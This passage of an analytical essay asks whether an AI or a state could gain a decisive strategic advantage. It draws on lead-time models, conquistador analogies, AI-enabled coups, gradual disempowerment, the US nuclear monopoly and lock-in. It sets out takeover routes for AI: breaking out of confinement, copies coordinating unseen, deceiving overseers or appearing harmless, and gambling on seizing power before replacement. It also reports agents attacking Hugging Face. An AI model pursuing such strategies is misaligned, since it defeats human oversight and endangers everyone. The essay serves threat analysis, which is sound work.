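The Gulf War is weaker evidence about a war with a nuclear power. The coalition's aircraft had no confirmed success against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have to find nearly all of its launchers. The coalition also bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war, and it left Saddam Hussein in power.

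### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

A decisive lead may not require a fast takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He worried mainly that an AI inside the leading project might take over the world, even if the people running the project wouldn't.

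Kokotajlo compared countries by Elo rating and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which would give it a 90 per cent chance of victory. He thought that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead would shrink from 30 years to between about four months and three years. He put the chance that one project would gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

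Nobody can test comparisons between militaries of different eras, and these comparisons leave out supplies. Germany in 1939 imported most of its oil, and in a war against the world of 1910, its opponents could have refused to sell it any. The comparisons are more convincing for individual weapons, since a few modern warships could have sunk a much larger fleet built decades earlier.

Critics argued that no project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use every public idea plus its own hoard, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most ideas, even if all the others together discover far more. If having more ideas speeds up discovery, the leader's hoard grows faster than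 anyone else's.

A few months later, Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead in ideas, which is how many more ideas the leader has than the follower, with a lead in time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present position.

He compared projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind provides most of the acceleration for both cars at once. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks a great deal.

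A worked example shows how much this matters. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader more capable by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A four-month lead gives a twofold advantage in capability if capability doubles every four months, and a 16-fold advantage if it doubles every month. The 16-fold advantage depends on the lead still being four months long after progress has sped up.

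Suppose every 40 new ideas double a project's capability. Two projects each gain 10 ideas a month, and the leader is 40 ideas, or four months, ahead. Both then speed up to 40 ideas a month. Any part of the speed-up that comes from shared research reaches both at once, while the follower gets the rest four months after the leader. The table shows the leader's position afterwards.

| Share of the speed-up from shared research | Lead in ideas | Lead in time | Lead in capability |
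|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 4 months | 16 times |
| 50% | 100 | 2.5 months | 5.7 times |
| 90% | 52 | 1.3 months | 2.5 times |
| All | 40 | 1 month | 2 times |

If 90 per cent of the speed-up comes from shared research, the leader is further ahead in ideas than before, but its lead in time has shrunk by two-thirds and its advantage in capability has barely grown.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. In both versions of his argument, the result depends on how much of its progress the leader can keep to itself.

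### AI research by AI

A project could keep more of its progress private if its own AI systems did the research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

If a project automated its research four months before anyone else and became ten times faster, it would make as much progress in those four months as it previously would have made in a little over three years. To gain a lead of 20 to 30 years in the same period, it would have to become 60 to 90 times faster. It would also need that speedup in military technology, where progress depends on factories and tests as well as software.

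The acceleration measured so far is much smaller. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, four months of work produce less progress than eight months did at the earlier pace. Progress could accelerate much more if AI takes over more of the research, unless new ideas become harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them.

### The gaps between developers

Recent gaps between AI developers have been short. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In late 2025, it estimated the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about three months.

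The leader among American companies also changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games within two months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

These comparisons may leave out a developer's best models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. So a company could be further ahead than its public scores suggest, though its rivals may have unreleased models too.

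A company with a lead of two or three months would become 16 times as capable as its nearest rival only if capability doubled every two or three weeks. A country with a seven-month lead would need capability to double about every seven or eight weeks. In both cases, the leader would also have to stay the same number of months ahead as progress accelerated.

### Whether a company could pull ahead

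In a guest section of Grace's guide, Christiano argued that a small group with a new technology usually either sells it, because it is worth more when more people use it, or falls behind larger groups. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would raise its output to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world economy at the time. A 1,000-fold increase would raise it to only $1 trillion, less than the world's military spending at the time.

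This arithmetic is less reassuring for larger projects, since a company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. One reader objected that a project could steal what others produced instead of outproducing them. Christiano replied that a rich company would be more likely to have its own assets seized by force. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also needs large investments in people and equipment.

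Christiano was more open to the idea that a state could pull ahead. In a comment that Kokotajlo's review quotes, he agreed that a major power might gain a technological lead and "eventually be able to win a war handily". He expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerated. Kokotajlo replied that he was thinking of a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, taking over the American government from within, and had never imagined a company fighting it.

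### Whether a country could outgrow the world

A country might not need a war either. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone. If two countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. But in an industrial explosion, growth may keep speeding up. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

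Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years and six times after 40. The formula gives it infinite output in year 50, so it can describe only part of the path.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to win this way. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America's share can't grow eightfold from a quarter, but Forethought estimates that a similar change would take it to about 70 per cent. America and its allies together already produce more than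 half.

Copying is a bigger obstacle. American AI companies could make a lot of money selling their systems abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. German factories, for example, might then build many of the new robots, and German engineers could learn how they worked. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking many profitable sales.

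In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a critic who appears to be Kokotajlo argued that copying happens at human speed. If technology were advancing 100 times faster than usual, he said, a product would be obsolete by the time human engineers had taken it apart and learned to make it. The essay's author asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, when copiers start with more clues. The critic had been imagining that only one country had superintelligence, and he accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if other countries had it too.

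A rival whose AI was six months behind would be between these cases. The essay's author estimated that, in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. He accepted that a rival might then copy too slowly to keep up. But if AI progress levelled off while industry still had years of expansion ahead, the rival could get AI nearly as good and use that time to recover.

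The essay also considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought expected capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that faster growth would be more plausible if AI had already gone through an intelligence explosion in software.

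### What rivals can do

Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene. The least violent way to intervene is theft. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal American companies' key algorithms, or the weights of a finished model, the numbers that make up the trained system. If China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion at once. The leader would lose most of its head start, though China would still need enough chips to run as many copies of the researcher as the leader could.

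Weaker projects could also combine. Kokotajlo thought that sharing AI research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. This objection will weaken if AI systems do the research, since their developers can send one another models and results as files. A successful coalition would itself count as a project, and could gain a decisive advantage over everyone outside it.

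Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Developers could put data centres underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

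This threat deters a project only if rivals can tell when to act. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether the AI inside has begun to improve rapidly. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres might also start the war that the attacker hoped to avoid. And sabotage can lengthen a lead as well as shorten it, because the project with the best hacking AI could disrupt its rivals. A fast takeoff would favour the leader by giving rivals less time to notice and by improving the leader's hacking AI sooner.

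A leader may also give up some of its lead voluntarily. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for everyone. If the two are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause for safety while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. The model is simplified and the preprint has not been peer reviewed, but it describes a real problem for a cautious leader, whose rival could catch up without stealing or sabotaging anything.

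## Starting position, resources and access

A system could be far more capable than every rival and still own almost nothing. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo cites Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized large territories or trade routes in the early 1500s with a few hundred or a few thousand soldiers. He uses them as counterexamples to the common assumption that a system would have to be more powerful than the rest of the world combined before it could take over, which he calls a "simplistic model" of conquest. Christiano's estimate of a 10,000-fold gain in productivity implies the same assumption.

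### Three conquests

Cortés landed near Veracruz in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and about 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés won allies on his way inland, entered the city as a guest and, by his own account, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out in the summer of 1520, inflicting heavy losses, but he came back with a huge allied army. Tenochtitlán surrendered on 13 August 1521.

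In 1532, Pizarro led 168 soldiers into the Inca Empire, which had perhaps 12 million people. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his largely unarmed escort and captured him. A year later, Pizarro occupied the capital, Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

Albuquerque wanted to control Indian Ocean trade by holding a few ports, usually with only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He took Goa in 1510, lost it to a much larger army, and recaptured it the same year with about 1,700 men. In 1511 he took Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, from perhaps 20,000 defenders. Portugal did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515, and Albuquerque's attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that he had completed his plan by 1513.

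### Allies, disease and cunning

Historians give local allies much more credit for the fall of Tenochtitlán than the popular story does. Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the besiegers. Most of the others were subjects or old enemies of the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for about 20 days before joining him with 10,000 to 20,000 warriors, according to Learn's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*.

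The evidence from Peru is similar. *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?* (Pringle, 2010) describes a study of skeletons from two Inca cemeteries near Lima, which suggests that Andean people played a part in the conquest, perhaps quite a large one. NOVA's *The Great Inca Rebellion* reports that the Spanish apparently needed years of fighting and thousands of Indian allies to defeat the empire.

These allies had their own reasons to fight. In *The Aztec Empire*, a student paper based largely on an account by Nahuatl-speaking writers, Gardiner argues that Spanish weapons and disease could not have beaten a united empire, but mattered because they showed subject cities that the Aztecs could lose. Gardiner cites modern estimates that the empire's emergency reserves fell from at least 250,000 men to about 43,000 once its main partners deserted.

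Disease also helped Cortés, though it came too late to explain his first successes. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) dates the arrival of smallpox in Tenochtitlán to September or October 1520, after the Aztecs had expelled the Spanish. Most Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, after only 80 days in power, and his young replacement had little time to secure the loyalty of subject towns. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, and he claimed that local people then asked him to choose new chiefs. Historians disagree about the death toll, but McCaa thinks it was much higher than in European outbreaks and lower than the half of the population that one early text reports.

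Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between two sons of the emperor Huayna Capac, who had died in an epidemic. Many historians think the epidemic was smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spanish. A report from the InterAmerican Institute revives an older theory that it was bartonellosis, a disease native to the Andes, which would mean Pizarro owed his opportunity to luck.

Kokotajlo emphasises technology and cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico, and thinks the Spanish and Portuguese had learned from earlier conquests how to divide and deceive strangers. The evidence for cunning is weak, because much of it comes from conquistadors praising themselves. The archaeologist David Carballo told Learn that native people were coaching Cortés "all the time". But their coaching also shows that a newcomer can use local knowledge, as an AI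 could with human helpers.

No epidemic or civil war helped Albuquerque, which makes his case useful for separating these causes. But he had better ships, local allies and the support of a king, and he wanted ports rather than an empire. The three cases show that a small force can decide the outcome of an existing conflict and later dominate the side it helped to win. None of them shows a small force with a slight advantage conquering a large, united state by itself.

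### Conquest by accumulation

Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. If an army of 500 doubled with every victory, eight victories would bring it to 128,000. It would never have to outweigh all its opponents at once. But with a 90 per cent chance of winning each battle, it would win all eight only

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

or 43 per cent of the time. A defeat can also make allies leave. Restall describes how tens of thousands of them went home in June 1521 after the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards, then returned when the defenders retreated.

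Conquerors who failed also get less attention. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. A Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese off southern China in 1521. The Spanish took decades to subdue the Chichimecs of northern Mexico and did not conquer some Maya states until the late 1600s, according to Learn. These peoples had no single emperor to capture. Neither does the modern world, so an AI that captured one government would still face nearly 200 others.

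Unlike Cortés's men, who could feed and defend themselves, an AI needs someone to supply its electricity and chips. But an AI that copied itself could survive defeats that would have destroyed a human expedition. It also would not have to fight openly. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers end up in charge.

### Four starting positions

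How much an AI needs at the start depends on what it can already reach. The table compares four positions.

| Starting position | Resources at hand | People it needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to its developer's servers | The developer's chips, code and data, as far as its permissions allow | Staff who grant access, unless it can break out | Monitoring, isolation or a shutdown |
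| Widely used in the economy | Customers' accounts, software and private information | Customers who keep delegating to it, and people who run the hardware | Customers switching to another system, or the developer withdrawing it |
| Built into armed forces and government | Weapons, intelligence and the authority of official orders | Technicians, suppliers and officials who obey its instructions | Human approval, separate chains of command, mutiny or foreign attack |
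| Directed by a small human group | The group's money, legal powers and contacts | The group, plus officials who obey or stand aside | Courts, rival officials, defectors or the AI's refusal |

The confined system may have the most computing power per copy but the least access to the world. It would have to gain access through persuasion or hacking, and its developer could stop the attempt by switching off one set of machines. Copies of a widely used system can already reach thousands of organisations, but each has a separate task and limited permissions, so they would have to coordinate without anyone noticing.

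An AI directed by a small group could begin with the group's legitimate authority, and it wouldn't need money or weapons of its own. At first it would increase the group's power. It would gain power for itself only if the group came to depend on it or it deceived the group.

### Seizing power inside one state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, the need for many people to cooperate. An automated army might carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in August 1991, for example, troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

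Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer or insider could train a secret loyalty into a system that others then adopt, and that system might pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. An AI whose secret loyalty was to its own goals could use the same methods.

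On this route, the plotters take over an army instead of having to defeat one. They may not even need most of it, because small units can succeed if everyone else waits to see who is winning, much as Cortés's allies did. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful.

The main objection is that plotters can't use an automated army until a state has built one. Armed forces buy equipment slowly, and commanders have good reason to test whom automated systems obey. They could also give different units different systems, so that a hidden loyalty in one system would not give plotters control of every unit. These precautions would probably work if states took the time to apply them, but a state that feared falling behind a rival might skip them. Plotters who succeeded would also control only one country.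 Even if that country were the United States, other nuclear powers could resist.

### Gradual handover

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a world in which people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and a company might raise its profits by misleading its customers. These mistakes would become harder to correct as AI systems took over more of the reasoning. In a second, more abrupt scenario, some systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well while doing so serves them. A war or other crisis then sets off a series of failures from which people can't recover.

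*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why institutions might stop serving people even if no AI plots against humanity. Ordinary people have bargaining power because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and fighting, a government could fund and defend itself without its citizens. Some oil-rich states already fund themselves largely without taxing their citizens. Economic and political changes could also reinforce each other. For example, highly automated companies could use their profits to lobby for rules that favour further automation.

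Critics reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and could ask their AI systems to warn them when they were losing influence. This would be a substantial protection if the systems faithfully served their users. But competition could make the warnings hard to act on. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, even if both owners would prefer a rule that slowed them equally. Votes and property rights also protect people only as long as institutions enforce them.

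### How far AI is integrated

AI use is widespread but uneven. In late 2025, a US Census Bureau survey found that fewer than one in five American firms were using AI. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey, most organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but fewer than a quarter were scaling up AI agents, and 39 per cent reported any effect on their operating profits. Most American firms could therefore manage without AI then, though the figures don't show how many critical functions depended on it at the firms that used it. Use has probably grown since.

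Governments have also adopted AI quickly. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it launched a platform intended to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Staff who use these models do not put them in command of anything, but they may share their plans with the models and be influenced by the answers. Some drones in Ukraine give AI direct control, using it to steer to a target after jamming cuts their link to the operator. Each drone makes one narrow decision, and people still choose where to send it.

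### Whether wide use gives AI power

Wide use gives an AI access, but it also gives its users better defences. A bank can use AI to find flaws in its software and to watch for suspicious payments, including payments by other AI agents. Such defences help only if the defending systems are about as capable as the attacker and don't share its aims or weaknesses. A bank that uses copies of one model both to make payments and to check them is much less protected than it appears.

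When many organizations rely on one supplier, access to that supplier can also give access to all of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The damage was accidental, and technicians repaired most of the machines within days or weeks. An AI with the same reach could choose when to cause such a failure and interfere with the repairs.

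An AI's bargaining power depends most on whether its users can stop using it. An airline that still employs people who can plan its flights can switch off a suspect AI and accept some delays. If it dismissed those people years ago, switching off the AI might ground the airline, and its managers would have a strong reason to ignore early warnings. An AI could therefore gain bargaining power simply because people had not kept an alternative.

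## Gaining power, using it and keeping it

A state or an AI that could overpower everyone else might choose not to, and one that did might lose control within a few years. Having a decisive advantage, using it and keeping control therefore each need separate evidence. The period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, is the most useful case because it bears on all three.

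### The American nuclear monopoly

The US nuclear monopoly began with the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, and ended with the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949. The figures in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. A kiloton is the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the last column is the total yield divided by the number of weapons.

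| Year | Weapons | Total yield (kilotons) | Average yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 25 |

Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, puts the Hiroshima bomb at 13.5 kilotons and a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954 at 15,000 kilotons. The hydrogen bomb had 12 times the power of the whole US stockpile of 1948.

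The early bombs were far from ready for use. The historian David Alan Rosenberg wrote in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that each weighed about 10,000 pounds, and that 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry them, all from one unit in New Mexico. The B-29 needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet targets and return, and it was a slow propeller plane that would have had to get past Soviet fighters.

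American planners did not expect the atomic bomb to win a war by itself. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes Pincher, a 1946 draft plan in which bombers flying from Britain, Egypt and India would attack Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for an invasion. The later plans Broiler and Crankshaft kept the early atomic offensive. Crankshaft's planners considered attacking civilians to break Soviet morale, but backed away because they didn't understand how such attacks would do that.

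In May 1949 a committee submitted the Harmon Report, on the likely effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities, to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. The committee expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without defeating the country, and warned that they might unite the Soviet people. The Joint Chiefs approved a new war plan, Offtackle, that December. According to Holloway, the American planners assumed that Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe despite the bombing, and that the Allies would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa. Soviet planners seem to have expected much the same war.

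### Calls for preventive war

Some well-known people wanted the United States to act before its nuclear monopoly ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that it should threaten the Soviet Union with war, and fight one if necessary, to stop any other country from acquiring the bomb. He hoped to prevent a later war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), also names as advocates Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Quester, a political scientist, even includes Leo Szilard, who had petitioned for restraint in 1945.

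The idea of preventive war also reached the White House. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini concluded that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage. According to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs forwarded the board's report with brackets around the paragraphs on preventive war, so that President Truman could consider them carefully. In 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, publicly recommended preventive war, and the air force removed him from his post.

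Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, when military planners thought mainly about winning a war. But Truman rejected preventive war at the time, whatever his reasons.

Quester's explanation is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's internal think tank, also considers Americans' moral aversion to starting wars the most important reason. It adds that officials wrongly hoped to keep the bomb from others by buying up the world's uranium, and that the diplomat George Kennan had argued that Stalin was less reckless than Hitler. The study says there was "no serious American contemplation" of preventive war, which is hard to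 reconcile with the bracketed report. Gentile's evidence shows that senior officers took the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone with the authority to order an attack came close to doing so.

### An advantage not used, or never decisive

On one reading, the United States had a decisive strategic advantage and declined to use it. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that the country could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible, then threatened to destroy any rival's nuclear industry. *Historical Trends on Preemption* asks why Washington didn't use such threats to impose the Baruch Plan, its 1946 proposal to put all nuclear industry under international control. The United States could have threatened to destroy one Soviet city after another, as it had just done to Japan.

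On the other reading, the advantage was never decisive. Japan had already lost its navy and much of its industry when it surrendered. The Soviet Union had just won a war that killed more than 20 million of its people, and its army could probably have reached the English Channel. Holloway finds that American pressure made Stalin more stubborn because he feared that any compromise would look weak. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a warning, but those planes couldn't carry atomic bombs.

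The second reading fits the years up to 1948 much better, because nobody could have conquered the Soviet Union with 13 bombs. Quester also judged that a preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution. The victors would have had to police the largest country in the world to stop it from starting again.

But the shortage of bombs was partly a choice. The stockpile grew by four weapons in 1947 and by 120 in 1949, so a government determined to dominate the world could probably have expanded production sooner. Will and ability are harder to separate in practice than in Bostrom's definition, because a power that doesn't intend to dominate others may never build the means to do so.

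American nuclear strength also kept growing after the monopoly ended. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, according to *Excerpts from NSC-68*, from a government strategy paper of April 1950. The United States had 299 in 1950 and 1,703 in 1954. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, explains that NSC-68 called for strength so overwhelming that the Soviets would retreat from territory they held without a shot being fired. Rearmament took two years to shift the balance, and by then Truman's government was about to leave office. By the end of 1954, Eisenhower's government had settled for a defensive strategy. A democracy can easily miss an opportunity that takes years to prepare and lasts only a few years.

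Governments may also misjudge how long their lead will last. The Soviet test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. American and British aircraft detected it by collecting radioactive particles from the air, but the Modern War Institute points out that a superintelligence would probably leave no such sign. A country could therefore lose its lead without realising it had one. An AI might also find it hard to tell whether it was strong enough to win, particularly if its opponents were hiding their own systems.

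### The United States after 1991

The United States had a second opportunity when the Soviet Union collapsed. In early 1992 a Pentagon draft proposed that the country's first objective be to prevent a new rival from emerging. Officials rewrote it after *The New York Times* published extracts. American military spending fell from over 5 per cent of GDP in 1990 to about 3 per cent in 1999. The United States also paid to help Russia secure its nuclear weapons and supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. China's economy grew from about 6 per cent of the size of America's in 1991 to nearly two-thirds by 2024.

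This restraint may have extended to nuclear weapons. In 2006, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States had achieved, or would soon achieve, nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Preble and Ruiz (2026) discuss this argument in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*. They doubt that a superior arsenal brings any leverage, because leaders in past crises, such as the one over Cuba in 1962, experienced their superiority as irrelevant or dangerous. But those leaders had good reason to fear retaliation, so their caution is weak evidence about how someone without that fear would behave.

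Other powers have been less restrained. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes how Rome kept attacking supposed threats until none remained. It also notes that the world dreaded what Hitler would have done with a monopoly on the bomb. The American record is therefore better evidence about one democracy, which could get much of what it wanted through trade and alliances, than about powerful actors in general.

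### Whether an AI would hold back

Bostrom argued that several of the things that restrain human organisations might not restrain a superintelligence. One is their attitude to risk. A state typically won't gamble all its territory on a 10 per cent chance of having ten times as much, although the average outcome is the same. If a country's satisfaction rises with the square root of its territory, the gamble is worth

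0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32

compared with 1 for keeping what it has. An AI whose goal was to make as much of something as possible might value every extra unit of resources equally. It would then accept the gamble as soon as its chance of winning rose above 10 per cent.

Nobody knows whether training tends to produce goals like that. Even an AI that had them should wait if its chances of success were improving, for example from 20 per cent this year to 80 per cent next year. It would have more reason to hurry if it expected its developer to replace it before then, and even an AI with modest goals might then gamble.

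Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to have fewer internal conflicts. Truman had to deal with Congress, allies and rival armed services, and he kept atomic bombs under civilian control partly because he didn't want officers to decide when to use them. A single AI agent would have no such factions, but a group of copies might. For example, one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Its refusal didn't stop the attack, but a single copy could ruin a secret plan by warning people. An AI that still worked through a company or an army would also face some of that organisation's internal conflicts.

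A lack of moral restraint matters most if Quester is right about why the United States held back. Developers try to train AI systems not to harm people. A system that had learned this well might refuse to seize power even when it could, but one that had only learned to appear harmless would have no such restraint.

Moral concern can also be a reason to seize power. Russell wanted to threaten war because he thought it would save lives in the long run, and an AI might reason similarly about preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Bostrom noted that a superintelligence might be able to take over with much less bloodshed than a human army, which would weaken one of the main moral objections to seizing power.

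These arguments make the American example a poor guide to what an AI would do, but they don't show that an AI would attack. The arguments mostly depend on the AI's goals. A cautious AI that valued human life might behave much like Truman, and an ambitious one with nothing to lose might act long before its advantage was decisive.

### Why human regimes end

An AI that took over the world would form a singleton, at least for a time. Bostrom argued in 2005 that a singleton could prevent wars and arms races, but that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation, because there would be no other society to do better. He also expected better surveillance and communications to make singletons easier to create and maintain.

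The economist Bryan Caplan examined the weaknesses of totalitarian governments in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). War destroyed Nazi Germany, but Stalin and Mao died in power, and their successors relaxed the systems they had built. Caplan therefore considered succession a serious weakness. Another was the existence of freer and richer countries, which could make even loyal officials lose faith in the regime. A world government would not have this problem, and longer lives for rulers could postpone succession. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more.

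A regime that faces the same risk of overthrow, r, every year has a chance of (1 − r)^n of lasting n years. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, its chance of lasting a century is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

or 13 per cent. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is less than two in a billion. A permanent regime would need a risk that falls towards zero, and falls quickly. If the 2 per cent risk halved every ten years, the regime would have about a 67 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If it halved only every 100 years, the chance would be about 2 per cent.

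The table shows how AI might affect the main causes of a regime's fall.

| Cause | What AI could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | An AI need not age or die | Replacing old models with new ones, or choosing a human ruler's heir |
| Revolt | Machines could do the work, policing and fighting that rulers now need people for | Sabotage, or disobedience by AI systems |
| Outside rivals | A regime with a decisive advantage could disarm them | Rivals that hid or escaped |
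| Changing values | A regime could store its goals exactly and test new systems against them | Disputes about how old goals apply to new situations |

AI would help most with succession and revolt, including for a human dictator, since a loyal automated army would not change sides when he died. But his heirs might still fight over who commanded it.

### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that it would be technically feasible for an AI-based institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call this outcome lock-in. Their argument does not establish that it will happen.

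The institution would first have to store its goals without errors. Computers can do this by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each of five copies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing the majority would be about

10 × 0.001³ = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. More copies, or more frequent checks, would make it far smaller.

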